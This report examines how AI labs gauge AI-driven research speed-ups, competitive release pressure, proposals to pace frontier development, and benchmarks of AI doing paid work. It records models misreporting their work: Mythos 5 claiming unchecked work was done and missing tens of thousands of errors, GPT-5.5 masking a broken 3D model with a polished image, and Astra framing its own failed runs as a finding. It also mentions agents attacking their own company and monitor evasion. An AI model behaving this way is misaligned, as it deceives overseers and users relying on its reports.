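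The measure also stops working when models can do almost all the tasks. Anthropic reports that METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR would have needed harder tasks to find one, but tasks that take a skilled person several weeks are expensive to write and time.

### Staff surveys

Employees see how a model performs in their actual work, so surveys of them cover things that benchmarks leave out. But employees have to guess how long the same work would have taken without the model. Anthropic's February 2026 finding about its models' effect on research was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). If three of them changed their answers, the result would shift by about 19 percentage points.

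Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all. The geometric mean of their answers, an average less affected by a few very high numbers, was about four times. Yet Anthropic estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. These figures could both be true if the model speeds up only part of the work. For example, making 60% of the work four times faster makes the whole only 1.8 times faster.

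METR suspects that the employees' answers were too high. One possible reason is that people count work they would never have done without AI, such as an extra chart for a presentation. The chart might have taken four hours by hand, but if nobody needed the chart, the model hasn't saved the company four hours.

### METR's trials with software developers

A controlled trial avoids guesswork by measuring how long people take with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports one that Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

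The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use it. The size of the slowdown was uncertain (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer), but the developers were clearly wrong to think AI had sped them up. This is a strong reason to distrust staff surveys that are not backed by measurements.

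The trial tested models that are now far out of date, on developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. People who know a project that well have less to gain from help. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reports that developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

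METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and these were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

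The more people depend on AI, the harder it becomes to find a fair comparison. A company could still randomize whole projects or teams, but few companies would agree to slow half of their research to measure the effect. Even a perfect trial would measure time spent on software tasks, so researchers would still have to work out what the result means for AI progress.

### The pace of capability growth

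The most direct test is whether new models are improving faster than before. Anthropic tracks this with its own version of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For years, the scores of Anthropic's best models rose along a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview's score jumped above that line in April 2026, and later models have stayed above it by a similar margin.

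Anthropic concludes that the jump happened once and did not start a faster trend. If AI had begun to speed up its own development in a compounding way, each new model should be further above the old trend line than the one before. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence covers only the five months from April to September, and a small change in slope would be hard to see in that time.

The scores are also uncertain. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, which includes Mythos 5's score. Anthropic recalculates the whole index when it adds new models. Recalculation alone lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, from 161.3 in June, which is most of the September gap between the two models.

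A faster trend would not prove that AI was the cause, because a company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. The index can also miss improvements in research skill. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi (2026), discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It is only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which he equates to about a month of progress, but it did much better on a test based on Anthropic's own engineering work.

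The index is also slow to show a change. A model that speeds up research in September affects the scores only when the models it helped build are ready for testing. By then, the company may have been working at the new pace for months.

### Anthropic's "low" rating for Fable 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low for Mythos 5.1, which is available to the public as Fable 5.1. It concluded that the model could not replace its research staff and that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

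Anthropic's most important evidence was its employees' experience with Mythos 5.1. They found that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and ignored important instructions. It also kept trying things that weren't working. Anthropic published no examples for this model and found the weaknesses milder than in some earlier models.

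Anthropic had given more detail on Mythos 5 in June. Among 886 ordinary uses by employees, it found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which the model reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case, an employee asked the model to monitor a new software release. The model was searching for only one type of error, so it reported that all was well while about 77,000 errors of another type built up. It later underestimated the number of errors in the incident by a factor of 20.

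These mistakes are good evidence that the model can't replace senior researchers. They are weaker evidence about the pace of research, since an assistant that makes a serious mistake in one in twenty tasks can still save a lot of time if people catch the mistakes.

#### A test built from Anthropic's own engineering problems

Anthropic also has an internal test called CoBench. A model gets the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they were at some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model compares the answer with the cause the engineers found.

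Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Zvi reports August scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2. In September, on a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.

CoBench is closer to real work than the older benchmarks, and its answers are unlikely to be in public training data. However, Mythos 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic thinks this may be because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. Finding the cause of a fault is also only one part of research, so a model could score 85% and still be bad at deciding which experiment to run next.

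#### METR's tests

METR's assessment used scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic researcher and three tests of its own. In one of these tests, the model had to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a limited budget. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models on similar tasks.

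The other two tests required more judgment. In one, the model had to carry out an open-ended research project and write a report, and in the other, it had to assess conceptual arguments. It performed below expert level on both. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would still noticeably speed up researchers.

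This supports Anthropic's rating but does not independently confirm it. METR called its assessment preliminary, relied heavily on information from Anthropic, and did not try to verify whether the model met any threshold in the company's policies. It also only suspected that the model's skills were not enough to drastically accelerate AI research.

#### How confident Anthropic is

In August, Anthropic still judged that the pace had not doubled, but said "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE. Its most concrete tests had become too easy, and it was seeing early signs of a possible speed-up. In February, it had already admitted that ruling out that an older version of the threshold had been crossed required more subjective assessments than it would like.

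Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed many of its measures of research speed from the public version of its August report because they are commercially sensitive. It also concedes that these measures lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

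The evidence that Mythos 5.1 can't replace Anthropic's researchers is much stronger than the evidence that it hasn't greatly sped them up. The first claim is based on many observed mistakes, a test score well below the company's limit and METR's results, while the second is based on an imprecise index and figures the public can't see.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind had similarly seen no significant acceleration as of October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

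In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This need not conflict with the October statement, because AI can be essential to progress without making it faster than before. Anthropic similarly believes that its models have been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but it sees no clear sign of a dramatic acceleration. If both companies are right, a steady rate of progress may not reveal a growing dependence on AI.

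OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but it judges each category separately, so the rating does not show whether the model speeds up AI research. The skills overlap because both kinds of work involve long programming tasks. But it is often clear within hours whether an attack works, while a research idea may take weeks of computing to test, so a model can be much better at hacking than at research.

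### Fable 5's limits on AI development

Companies can also worry that their models will speed up other developers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models. The limits covered work such as pretraining software, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design, but not most other AI research.

Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could help others build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical limits would keep the model from helping those most willing to break the terms.

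At first, users got no notice when the limits applied. Fable 5 would become less helpful through changes to the user's prompt, the model's internal activity or its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Willison (2026) raised the problem on his blog under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Users can switch to another tool after a refusal, but a deliberately weakened answer may lead them to spend days looking for a mistake in their own work or to conclude that a good idea has failed. An outside researcher testing Fable 5 on these tasks would also underestimate what the model could do.

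*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, accepted the limits on cybersecurity and biology, which users could see, but called the hidden limits the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story. Others suspected commercial motives. A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* suggested Anthropic had probably trained the model on internal documents, and that the hidden limits would also keep it from revealing trade secrets. Anthropic's system card calls these limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading.

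Anthropic changed the limits two days after the launch. In its apps, a blocked request now went to the latest Claude Opus model, and the user got a notice. For developers who connected their own software, Fable 5 refused these requests by default and gave a reason, but developers could have an Opus model answer instead. Anthropic maintained that the limits were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

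Making the limits visible answered the complaint about secrecy, but not the one about competition. Anthropic's own researchers could still use the unrestricted model, so the limits slowed its rivals but not Anthropic. This makes sense if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it holds back, but Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of that. The limits also apply to academics who want to study how pretraining affects safety and have no plans to compete.

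The limits on AI development probably made little difference to the industry's pace. Large rivals have strong models of their own, and anyone else could still get help from Opus. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 in September, it gave biology and cybersecurity as examples of the fields it blocked and did not list AI development. Those were only examples, so the limits may still be in place.

### Speed-up before release

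A company can benefit from a model's research skills without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff can still use it. Withholding such a model prevents outsiders from misusing it or using it to build their own models faster, but it does not slow the company's own research.

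A criterion that applies only at public release would therefore come too late. The important decision is whether a company lets its own researchers use the model, and how much of their work they hand over to it. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model to improve its successors applies at this point. OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development, but its High level requires only protection against theft, so a model could speed up OpenAI's research considerably before the framework required more.

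Faster internal research also increases the power of whoever controls the model. Anthropic recommends that companies whose models reach its AI research threshold make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Those employees would include the chief executive, who at OpenAI also decides whether to release the model.

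## How a release affects competition between AI developers

A release can speed up AI development even if the model does no research itself. Suppose a company plans to launch a model in June after four months of safety tests. In March a rival launches a better one and starts to win the company's customers, so the company moves its launch to April and drops half the tests. The rival's launch has made the company's model less safe, even if the rival's own model is safe.

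In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for its worry that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. The card also cites the company's charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

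### The GPT-4 forecasts

Before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI recruited people with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes in the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration in AI development. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

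OpenAI did not explain in the card why it went ahead without the extra six months. It did say it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement may not help much when a product has new abilities that are easy to use. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by raising demand for competing products in other countries.

OpenAI described its forecasting approach as "still experimental". It published no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected a six-month delay to make a large or a slight difference. Nobody can fully score the forecasts either, because OpenAI could compare the predictions for the launch it chose with what happened, but it will never know what rivals would have done if GPT-4 had come out in September 2023.

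### Marginal risk and rivals' releases

A company can argue that its release poses little marginal risk because people can already get the same capability elsewhere. This argument is often reasonable. Anthropic used a version of it for Fable 5.1, whose safeguards kept its performance on cyberattacks close to that of a model already on the market.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

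The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, but they could be only slightly stronger. If every other company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced a promise to delay development if the company considered itself the leader in the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. The promise would no longer apply if a rival caught up.

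#### Downloadable models as the alternative

The marginal risk argument is strongest when the existing alternative is a downloadable model, because nobody can withdraw it. But the downloadable model also has to match the new one on the skill in question. It could be close to the best closed models overall and still be much worse at hacking.

A company that relied on the overall comparison to justify releasing a model with strong hacking skills could therefore give attackers those skills sooner. It also shouldn't treat a downloadable model it expects in three months as if it already existed, since defenders can use those months to fix software.

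Because models differ in their safeguards, the relevant comparison is how much help attackers can actually get from each. An attacker may get less help from a strong closed model behind good filters than from an older downloadable model with its refusals trained away.

### Ten releases that each add 5%

Even if each release adds little risk, the total can grow a lot. Suppose each one raises the total risk by 5% compared with the day before. After ten releases, the risk is 63% above its starting level (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), though every developer could truthfully report that its release had added only 5%. If two companies took turns, each company's five releases would multiply the risk by about 1.28, even though neither had ever approved a release that raised it by more than 5%.

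One remedy is to compare every model with the same starting point. If the limit were 50% above that point, the eighth release would pass at 48% and the ninth would fail at 55%. Some thresholds already use a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. But OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it reduce the required safeguards as the surrounding risk rises, which brings back part of the problem.

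A fixed limit can also seem unfair. The company behind the ninth release would have to stop because of risk that other companies had mostly created, and blocking the release would not remove the 48% risk that already exists. The example also leaves out defenders, who may use the same models to reduce the risk between releases.

### Holding back alone

A developer can argue that if it holds back, less careful companies will take its place. Whether this is true depends on how many of its releases they replace. Suppose a careful company makes all ten releases above, and a less careful one would raise the risk by 8% with each release. If the careful company stops and the other makes all ten releases instead, the total risk rises by 116% rather than 63%. If the other company makes only six, the total risk rises by 59%, slightly less than if the careful company had continued.

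Anthropic's chief executive says a careful company can also influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

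Any developer can believe it is the careful one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei may still be right, but this is a good reason for someone outside a company to check whether its releases displace more dangerous ones.

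Many employees of AI companies doubt that one company can slow down by itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government in July to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, citing "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Here, cooperating means taking longer over safety, and a company that does so alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

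### Proposals to slow down together

An agreement could remove this penalty by slowing every company at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree to safety standards and to limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He hoped this would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

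On November 30, Amodei outlined legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He also presented several voluntary steps, including Anthropic's six-week delay. Rojas said the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI had paused some training and testing in September "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from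 falling behind. But it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

#### Perplexity as a measure

OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

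loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

A company can measure a model's perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before later training turns the model into an assistant. A limit on perplexity could therefore take effect long before a release decision. It would also cover improvements that a limit on computing power would miss, such as those from a more efficient training method.

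OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The acceleration may be partly an artifact. Zvi (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

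#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. He mainly objects that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

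| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. The two companies' curves can't be compared directly because each company measures loss on its own data.

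Kaplan would replace the single limit with three kinds of measurement: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants independent auditors inside the companies to verify the results. This would cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but some of these measurements are already hard to produce. Anthropic, for example, is unsure how much its models speed up its research.

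Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model may be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen et al. also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and could make a sudden jump in capability if it ended or someone broke it. They still favor the proposal because it would buy time and could lead to a better standard.

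It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stayed the same, the capability scores of downloadable reasoning models rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, particularly if companies under a limit put all their effort into later training.

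### Evidence that a launch changed rivals' timing

Two launches close together don't show that one caused the other. Suppose four rivals each release a model every 60 days, on independent schedules. The chance that a particular rival launches within 14 days after any given release is 14/60, or 23%. The chance that at least one of the four does is 65%.

Plans written before the first launch would be much better evidence. If a company had scheduled six weeks of testing, then cut it to two after a rival's surprise launch, internal messages might show why. The evidence that the launch caused the cut would be stronger if the company repeatedly shortened testing after surprise launches but not after launches announced months ahead. The length and scope of testing matter more than the launch date, since a company may also launch early because its tests went well.

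Delays can also provide evidence about competition between developers. When OpenAI announced details of its training pause in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By September 2, Anthropic had revealed its own temporary pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI's example may have made pausing easier, but Anthropic was also dealing with attacks by its own agents and might have paused anyway.

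Telling these explanations apart would require evidence of what Anthropic had planned before OpenAI's announcement. Amodei wants to place evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. They could record test plans and launch dates every month, before anyone knows what a rival will do next.

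## Whether the model can do people's paid work

A release can also harm people who never use the model. One such harm is economic displacement, the loss of jobs, hours or pay because AI does work that people were paid for. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI expected the model to affect even jobs that had required years of experience and education, such as legal services. It thought some workers might lose their jobs and wages might fall because the model was cheap. It also worried that established businesses would gain at the expense of others, since ChatGPT gives a single answer to questions such as which bagel place is the best in New York.

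OpenAI didn't estimate how many jobs GPT-4 would affect, and it set no threshold for this risk or the others in the system card. It planned to monitor the effects through surveys of users and companies, experiments on workers' performance, and a program that gave researchers access to its models. User surveys have to wait until people are using the model. Before release, a developer can mainly measure whether the model can do the work.

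### Exposure scores

The best-known early method rated tasks without having a model do them. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper, rated the tasks that make up each occupation in the United States by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality. A task counts as 1 if the model could do this directly, as one half if the model would need extra software, and as 0 otherwise. Both people and GPT-4 gave ratings.

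Suppose a job consists of ten tasks. A model could speed up four of them directly and three more with added software, but it couldn't help with the other three. The job's exposure score is:

(4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.55

Counting the software-dependent tasks at half weight is a convention. The score should be 0.4 if nobody ever builds the software and 0.7 if everyone has it.

By this method, language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. Higher-paid jobs were potentially more exposed. The paper did not predict how soon employers would adopt the technology.

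An exposure score of 0.55 can go with job cuts or with none, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the people in that job will lose it. If each of the ten tasks takes four hours a week, halving the time for seven of them saves 14 hours out of 40. A company with 20 such workers could then do the same work with 13, or keep all 20 and produce 54% more if customers wanted that much.

An employer also can't use the score to judge whether a model would do the tasks well, because the raters only read descriptions of the tasks. Judging that requires testing the model on the work itself.

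### Comparisons with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own jobs. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list and international health standards. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

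*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares three such tests, reports that these tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. This suggests that its work was usually as good as a professional's, at least when someone had already defined the task and collected the necessary files. Brand and Burnham note that office workers rarely get such tidy assignments. Some tasks have also become easier over time. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, but a model can now look up what happened.

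It is also hard to choose tasks that represent a whole occupation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. One who directs a camp might spend much of the day managing equipment, while one at a city community center mostly schedules rooms and does paperwork.

OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, so developers can train models on them. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, wrote new tasks in the same style and compared models' scores on the two sets.

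| Model | Score on the public tasks | Score on Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on Mercor's. Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they less easily explain why the order changed. The other models may have been trained more on the public tasks or similar ones. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that old tests become less useful, though the result fits what happened to the public cybersecurity tests.

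Later benchmarks are meant to be more realistic or more demanding. In Mercor's APEX-Agents, a model does the work of an investment banker, management consultant or corporate lawyer, and has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. Mercor had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the messy files explain only part of the difference from GDPval scores.

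GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose the fields where the most advanced models are worth the most, and left out government and real estate. They think many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Choosing fields this way makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to whether AI will displace workers. A clerk's employer may find an older, cheaper model good enough to replace the clerk, and holding back the newest model wouldn't prevent that.

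### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real employment because clients had already paid people for most of the work in it. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, include product animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

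Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work and whether it meets the instructions at least as well as the freelancer's does. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best result in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
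| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic published the last three figures in November 2026. In just over a year, the best result rose from the equivalent of 6 projects to 99. Forecasts based on the first result would have been badly wrong by the time anyone acted on them.

Part of the increase comes from better elicitation. In the first tests, models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham. By the time Fable 5 was tested, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics chip if the project required one. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that developed the index with the data company Scale AI, also added a second AI agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes.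 Its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this improved the results. But better conditions alone don't explain the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% with a longer time limit and better software.

Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% applies to the projects in the index, not to all remote work. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to the client, projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't easily view in a browser. As a result, the index contains a lot of visual design and very little of the negotiation and follow-up that many freelancers do.

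How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. METR's time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, which holds fairly well for software. On the Remote Labor Index, though, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A developer therefore can't use one time horizon to work out which occupations are at risk.

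### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work and got a much less impressive result. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data center research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt and no human help.

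Epoch's staff graded the results against a list of requirements for each task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

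Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. But the two are roughly equal on Epoch's general capability index, so the index would have been little help to an employer choosing between them. On the task of analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor, so an organization that usually hires contractors for this work might already use a model instead.

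The count of zero partly reflects how Epoch maintains the test. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes every task that models learn to do, models will always look unable to do the job. The sample is also very small, and the graders were judging models that could replace them and their colleagues.

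Fable 5.2 can match a freelancer on 41.3% of projects and still do none of Epoch's tasks well enough to work alone. Epoch's tasks require more background knowledge than a typical freelance project, and Epoch would hand a task over to the model only if its work met every requirement.

### From a passed task to a lost job

Whether an employer replaces a worker depends partly on cost. Suppose a client has a model try every project first and hires a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. The average cost per project is:

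A + C + (1 − p) × H

The client saves money if A + C is less than p × H, where A is the cost of the model's attempt, C is the cost of checking it, p is the model's chance of success and H is the freelancer's price.

In the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it uses the full budget and checking costs another $50, the client spends $200 on each attempt. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the client avoids an average of $100 in freelance fees on a $633 project, so hiring the freelancer directly would be cheaper. With the same costs, Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% would avoid an average of $261 in fees. The client would save $61, or about 10%, but freelancers would lose 41% of their projects.

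The calculation assumes that the model uses its whole budget and succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. For the median project, which costs $200, the client would lose money even with Fable 5.2. Lower AI prices could change that quickly, even if the model's abilities didn't improve.

Checking the model's work may cost much more than $50. A model that matches professionals on three tasks out of four saves less time than it seems to, because somebody has to check all four to find the bad one. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the checking with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. The 3D model it built was malformed, so it used an image generator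 to make an attractive picture, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the flaw.

The need for supervision protects some workers more than others. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more time planning, delegating and checking AI output, even if models reach top scores on these tests. But if one designer with a model can do the work of three, and clients don't want more designs, the other two may lose their jobs even though the model can't fully replace any of the three. Epoch's standard is whether a model can do a task alone, so it would miss this kind of displacement.

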